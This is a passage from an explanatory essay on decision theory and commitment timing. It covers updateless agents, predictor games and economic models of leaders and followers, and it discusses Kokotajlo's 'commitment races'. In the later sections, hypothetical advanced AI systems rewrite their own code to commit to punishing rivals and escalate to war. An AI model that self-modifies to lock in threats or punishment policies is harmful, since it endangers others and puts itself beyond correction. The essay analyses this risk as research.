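If the agent looks and sees a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so it should refuse. Looking first raises its average to $0.625.

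This assumes that Omega leaves the second bit unchanged when it imagines the hidden bit as 0. If Omega imagines the second bit as 0 too, the agent can no longer safely learn it before choosing. An agent that looks and sees a 1 gains nothing by being willing to pay, because Omega consults what the agent would have done after seeing a 0. An agent that sees a 0 still loses $0.25 on average by paying. An agent that looks first therefore refuses in both cases and gets nothing, while one that chooses without looking still expects $0.50.

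An agent that knows its predictor should therefore learn every fact the predictor holds fixed before choosing its policy. This matches the conclusion Demski and colleagues drew from the practice flips. An agent that doesn't know its predictor has to guess what the predictor will hold fixed, and a wrong guess about the second bit would cost it $0.50 or $0.125, depending on the direction of the error.

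The rule is least clear for mathematical facts, because Omega can't change one digit of pi without also changing the result of every method of computing it and every calculation that depends on those methods. *Doubts about Updatelessness* imagines two agents that both know the digit, and an Omega that changes only the most obvious computations. The first agent calculates the digit in an obscure way that Omega overlooks. In Omega's hypothetical, it still gets the true answer, notices the discrepancy, and agrees to pay because the payment isn't real. The second uses an ordinary method, so Omega changes its answer, and it believes the false digit and refuses. When the real digit is the one that wins the prize, Omega rewards only the first agent, although both would respond to a real demand in the same way.

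The post concludes that the game is unfair because it rewards the way an agent happens to calculate, and that there is no well-defined alternative mathematics for the agent to care about. On this view, being updateless about logic is a way of influencing the calculation that a predictor runs. That weakens the general case for an early selection stage, since an agent that doesn't expect anyone to run such a calculation can think for as long as it likes. It also means that the chance *k*/10 in the model has no fixed value until somebody specifies how Omega works, which was Wei Dai's complaint when Nesov first proposed the game.

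### Trusting a later self without predicting it

An early agent would have less need to fix its policy if it could be confident that its later self would use new results well. Demski and colleagues studied this confidence in 2025 by asking when an agent would not want to rewrite its own decision procedure. They prove in a few lines that an agent never gains by rewriting itself if it picks its whole policy from its prior in a single calculation. The proof assumes that outcomes depend on how the agent behaves and not on how it came to behave that way. A policy of rewriting itself and then acting differently is therefore worth exactly as much as a policy of acting differently without the rewrite.

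They don't find this satisfying, because a powerful agent can't settle every case in one calculation and has to reason further as cases come up. They borrow a stricter requirement from Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, under which an agent should be able to trust a later self whose acts it can't predict, based on more general facts about how that self reasons. The earlier selves in economists' models never have to meet this requirement, because they can predict what the later self will choose.

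Demski and colleagues then consider an agent that chooses its response to each observation separately, without knowing how it will respond to the others. This agent also has no wish to rewrite itself, but only if it never gets stuck in a pattern like the one where each copy of an agent settles for $10 because it expects the other to do the same. Demski and colleagues think this assumption is unjustified because it comes close to assuming that the agent already believes its own decisions are good.

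## When several agents try to commit first

A saver can take as long as they like to design a savings rule, because nobody else gains by acting first. Two firms planning new factories have less time, because whichever commits to a large factory first may persuade the other to build a small one. A firm that keeps deliberating can therefore lose the market to a faster rival. Economists have analysed this advantage since the 1930s, and more recent models let the firms choose when to commit.

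### Leading, following and waiting

In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg described how a firm can earn more by setting its output before its rival does. *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) uses an experimental market in which two firms sell the same good at a price of 30 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 6 to make. In theory, if the firms choose at the same moment, each produces 8 and earns 64. If one chooses first, it produces 12 and earns 72, while the other's best reply is to produce 6, which earns it 36.

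Such a model cannot explain who gets to lead, as Caruana and Einav (2005), in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, point out, because it simply gives one player the power to commit. Hamilton and Slutsky (1988), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly games*, let both firms choose. Each sets its output in one of two periods. A firm that waits sees what its rival did in the first period, while a firm that moves early doesn't know whether its rival is doing the same. If the only options are to commit to 12 or to wait, the payoffs are:

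| | Rival commits to 12 | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm commits to 12 | 0, 0 | 72, 36 |
| Firm waits | 36, 72 | 64, 64 |

When both firms commit, they produce so much that the price falls to the cost of production. Hamilton and Slutsky concluded that one firm would commit and the other would wait, since neither could then gain by changing its choice alone. But either firm could be the leader, and each would rather lead.

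In the symmetric solution, when the firms can also commit to outputs between 8 and 12, each commits to 10 two times in five and otherwise waits. Each expects to earn 58, less than the 64 each would earn if neither could move early.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, credit Thomas Schelling with seeing in 1960 that a player might not commit for fear that the other will commit too. In the table above, committing gains 8 if the rival waits and loses 36 if the rival also commits, so a firm should commit only if it thinks the chance of its rival committing is below about 18%. If the second firm's unit cost falls from 6 to 3, this threshold rises to about 22% for that firm and falls to about 15% for its rival. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that the low-cost firm leads under a criterion called risk dominance, which picks the less risky of two stable outcomes.

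To apply the criterion, each firm first treats all the beliefs its rival might hold about the outcome as equally likely. It then adjusts its plans and expectations until they are consistent with each other. Both firms therefore follow the same steps from the same starting point. If they started from different beliefs, each could conclude that it should lead.

Huck and colleagues had 30 students play the game for up to 30 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time. The students committed in the first period 61% of the time, but only about one in ten of those commitments was to the leader's output of 12. Followers also tended to produce slightly more when the leader produced more, although their best reply was to produce less. According to the line fitted to these responses, a follower would produce about 8.8 in response to 12, leaving the leader a profit of only about 38.

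These results are some evidence against the assumption that players correctly predict each other. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) drops that assumption and lets players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. For a realistic average number of steps, the model rules out Hamilton and Slutsky's leader-follower outcome. Some early movers instead commit to outputs between 8 and 12, as many of the students did. *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005) tests a variant in which firms announce which period they will move in before choosing outputs. Theory predicts that both will choose the first period, but a substantial proportion of players chose the second.

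### When demand is uncertain

Firms also commit before they know how well a product will sell. *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (Spencer and Brander, 1992) weighs the leader's advantage against the value of waiting to find out. *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (Ruble, 2016) describes this as comparing a leader's expected profit with the expected profit when both firms stay flexible.

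Suppose a random shock with an average of zero shifts the price in the market above. A leader that commits to 12 still earns 72 on average. If both firms wait to see the shock, each earns an average of 64 plus one ninth of the shock's variance, because they can expand when demand is strong and cut back when it is weak. Waiting is therefore better when the variance is above 72. With a shock of plus or minus 5, committing earns 72 and waiting earns 66.8. With a shock of plus or minus 10, waiting earns 75.1 and committing still earns 72.

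The firm faces a trade-off between commitment and flexibility even though it has no bias. Its preferences stay the same over time, and committing raises its profit only because the rival cuts its output in response.

According to van Damme and Hurkens, Spencer and Brander assume that a firm moving early knows when its rival moves. If both move early, each produces the ordinary 8, so they never both produce the leader's larger quantity. Under this assumption, two identical firms both move early when uncertainty is low and both wait when it is high. One may lead if it is much better informed than the other.

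A firm may also be able to commit to part of its output. Ruble considers a firm that can build some capacity early and add more later, after learning what capacity will cost. The firm should build early at least as much as a leader would want at the highest possible cost, provided that someone would still produce at that cost. An agent choosing a policy could similarly fix only the parts it would want under every prior it takes seriously. This doesn't help in Chicken, where no amount of daring is safe against every opponent.

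### Information that hurts

In Huck and colleagues' market, a firm that sees its rival's output before choosing its own earns 36, and a firm that can't see it earns 64. This loss of 28 involves no bias and arises only because the leader knows the follower will have the information. If the follower looked in secret, the leader would produce 8 and the follower would earn 64, the same as if it couldn't look.

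Van Damme and Hurkens describe a related 1993 result by George Mailath. One firm knows the state of demand, its rival doesn't, and only the informed firm may move first. In the outcome Mailath singles out, the informed firm moves first even if it could earn more on average by choosing at the same time as its rival. The rival knows the other firm is informed, so it would treat waiting as a clue about demand.

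An updateless follower could avoid the first kind of harm if the leader predicts its policy accurately. If its policy is to produce 8 whatever it sees, the leader does best by producing 8 too, and both earn 64. The follower does even better with a policy of producing 12 whatever it sees. The leader then does best by producing 6, and the follower earns the 72 that would normally go to the leader. But the leader could adopt the same policy, and then both would earn nothing.

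### Racing to decide

*The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) generalizes this conflict to agents that choose purely by expected consequences and therefore ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, even from someone who created the danger on purpose, unless it cares enough about its reputation. It also threatens others when it expects them to give in. Each agent can therefore gain by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

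Thinking for longer would lead to better commitments, but it also gives rivals more time to commit first. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players would both gain by letting a pot of money grow, but each gains more by taking it just before the other does.

Kokotajlo's "first" refers to what an agent has learned, not to a date. Agents learn about each other as they think, and an agent is "later" than a rival if it learned of the rival's commitment before making its own. An agent that predicts a rival's commitment before the rival is built could therefore be later than that rival. The selection stage, rather than the date, determines the order.

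| Model | When agents move | What they know about each other |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | In a fixed order | The follower sees the leader's output |
| Hamilton and Slutsky | Each picks one of two periods | A firm that waits sees any early move, and each firm correctly expects the other's choice |
| Spencer and Brander | Each moves early or late | A firm that moves early knows when its rival moves, and both know how much demand can vary |
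| Commitment race | No shared calendar | Whatever each agent's own thinking has revealed |

Updateless agents have a particular reason to race. Abram Demski has argued that they do well against updating agents, which have to respond to whatever policy they find. But when two updateless agents meet, each wants the other to be the one that responds, so each tries to settle its policy before learning anything about the other's. An agent in this race therefore gains by deciding with less information. Choosing a whole policy is also harder than choosing a single act, so racing agents face harder decisions and give them less thought.

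Kokotajlo's main example is a pair of advanced AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then change themselves to punish bullies. They disagree slightly about what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

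Suppose they have £100 to divide, and B has no use for more than £50. The Nash solution gives each of them £50. The other solution gives A £66.67 and B £33.33, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If B treats a demand for more than the Nash share as bullying, and A treats a demand for more than the other solution's share the same way, each sees an offer the other thinks is fair as an attack. In Kokotajlo's story they meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

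He calls his claims "weakly held" and says he isn't certain the problem is a big one. He also recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea a few years earlier, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

### Two drivers who can both commit

Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, shows how much depends on what the drivers believe. Each driver either commits to daring or waits and responds, which means swerving if the other has committed. If both wait, suppose that both swerve and get 0. For a driver who thinks the other commits with probability *p*, the options are worth

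- committing: 1 − 11*p*, as for always daring earlier
- waiting: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−1) = −*p*

Committing is better when *p* is below 0.1. If both drivers have correct beliefs and behave alike, each commits with probability 0.1, because at any lower rate both would want to commit and at any higher rate both would want to wait. On average, they crash once in 100 meetings and each gets −0.1. Both drivers' beliefs can also be correct if one always commits and the other always waits, but nothing in the game determines which driver does which.

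| A's estimate of the chance that B commits | B's estimate of the chance that A commits | What happens | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Each commits one time in ten | −0.1 each, on average |
| 5% | 5% | Both commit and crash | −10 each |
| 5% | 15% | A dares and B swerves | +1 and −1 |
| 15% | 15% | Both wait and swerve | 0 each |

If each driver puts the chance that the other will commit at 5%, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so both commit. Each estimate is only five percentage points lower than in the first row, but the chance of a crash rises from 1% to 100%. Two drivers who overestimate each other's chance of committing do better than two who estimate it correctly.

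The drivers don't have to be overconfident on average. Suppose a large group of drivers has estimates spread evenly between 0% and 20%, averaging 10%. Half of them commit, so a quarter of all meetings end in a crash, and the average payoff is −2.5.

If drivers could watch these meetings, they would see how many people commit and would raise their estimates, but their rivals would then have a reason to make the record look aggressive.

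### Whether capable agents would simply agree

In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one reader proposed a solution in which each agent first looks for a joint policy that both would accept. In Chicken, they could both swerve, or let a coin decide who dares, and either policy gives each an expected payoff of 0. If the other driver has committed to daring instead, the agent dares just often enough to make that driver's expected payoff negative. Daring 10% of the time is enough, because the committed driver then gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1. The agent loses an average of 1.9 instead of 1 whenever it meets such a driver, but drivers who foresee this policy have no reason to commit.

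The same commenter suggested that when agents disagree about fairness, each should limit the other's expected payoff to what it thinks the other deserves, minus a small penalty. In the £100 example, B could accept A's demand for £66.67 only 74% of the time. A's expected payoff is then £49.33, slightly less than the £50 it could have had by proposing an even split. If A makes the demand anyway because it sincerely thinks the split is fair, they lose about one deal in four instead of every deal.

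*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, originally went further, arguing that an agent could escape a rival's influence by not simulating the rival before making its own commitment. Within four days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating to disaster.

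Martín Soto replied to the commenter that finding a joint policy requires thinking about what the other agent will do, which an agent in a commitment race is afraid to do. If all the agents start out confident enough that the others will cooperate, or that this thinking is safe, they will find the policy and follow it. Otherwise they may commit before they find it. He also questioned the fallback, since the other agent might respond to punishment by punishing the first agent's idea of fairness. Each side's expectations again depend on its priors.

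Soto expected most deliberation to be safe in practice, and he thought agreement on a joint policy was one of the likelier good outcomes. But he saw no guarantee that the agents' early beliefs would be similar enough.

Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent bad commitments, because Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes even advanced agents to commit before they have done the thinking that would reveal the problem. To the objection that threats and damaging fights are rare among people, he replies that software could bind itself far more easily, by altering its own code, and might worry less about retaliation or reputation. He has no rebuttal to the suggestion that an agent hasty enough to lose a commitment race would be too gullible to be dangerous, but he warns against relying on it.

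### Timing without a common prior

Demski explains that shared beliefs are usually a reasonable assumption, largely because people have lived in the same world for a long time and learned much the same things. The assumption may fail for updateless agents that judge from a very early state, because they set that learning aside and nothing ensures that they do so in the same way.

Economists' advice to a single agent about timing mostly still holds without a common prior. An agent still gains by committing first against a rival that learns of the commitment and responds in its own interest. It should still commit only if it thinks a rival is unlikely enough to commit, and it can compare its own estimate with the thresholds of 10% in Chicken and 18% in the market. Greater uncertainty about demand still favours waiting, and so does uncertainty about what a rival will commit to. In Huck and colleagues'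 market, a firm that waits earns 49 if its rival is sure to produce 10, but an average of 50 if the rival is equally likely to produce 8 or 12, because it can adjust to either. Information can still hurt an agent whose rivals believe it has that information, unless they also predict that it won't respond.

The predictions about what happens when everyone follows this advice fail if the agents lack the right beliefs or information about each other. Hamilton and Slutsky's single leader emerges only if both firms expect the same one, and van Damme and Hurkens' low-cost leader only if both start their reasoning from the same beliefs. If each firm just chooses sensibly given its own beliefs, any of the four outcomes in the first table can happen, including the one in which both commit to 12. The 1% crash rate in Chicken requires each driver to be right about the other. Spencer and Brander's firms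 never both act as leaders, but only because a firm that moves early knows whether its rival is doing the same. Agents that fix their policies without knowing what the others are doing don't have that information.
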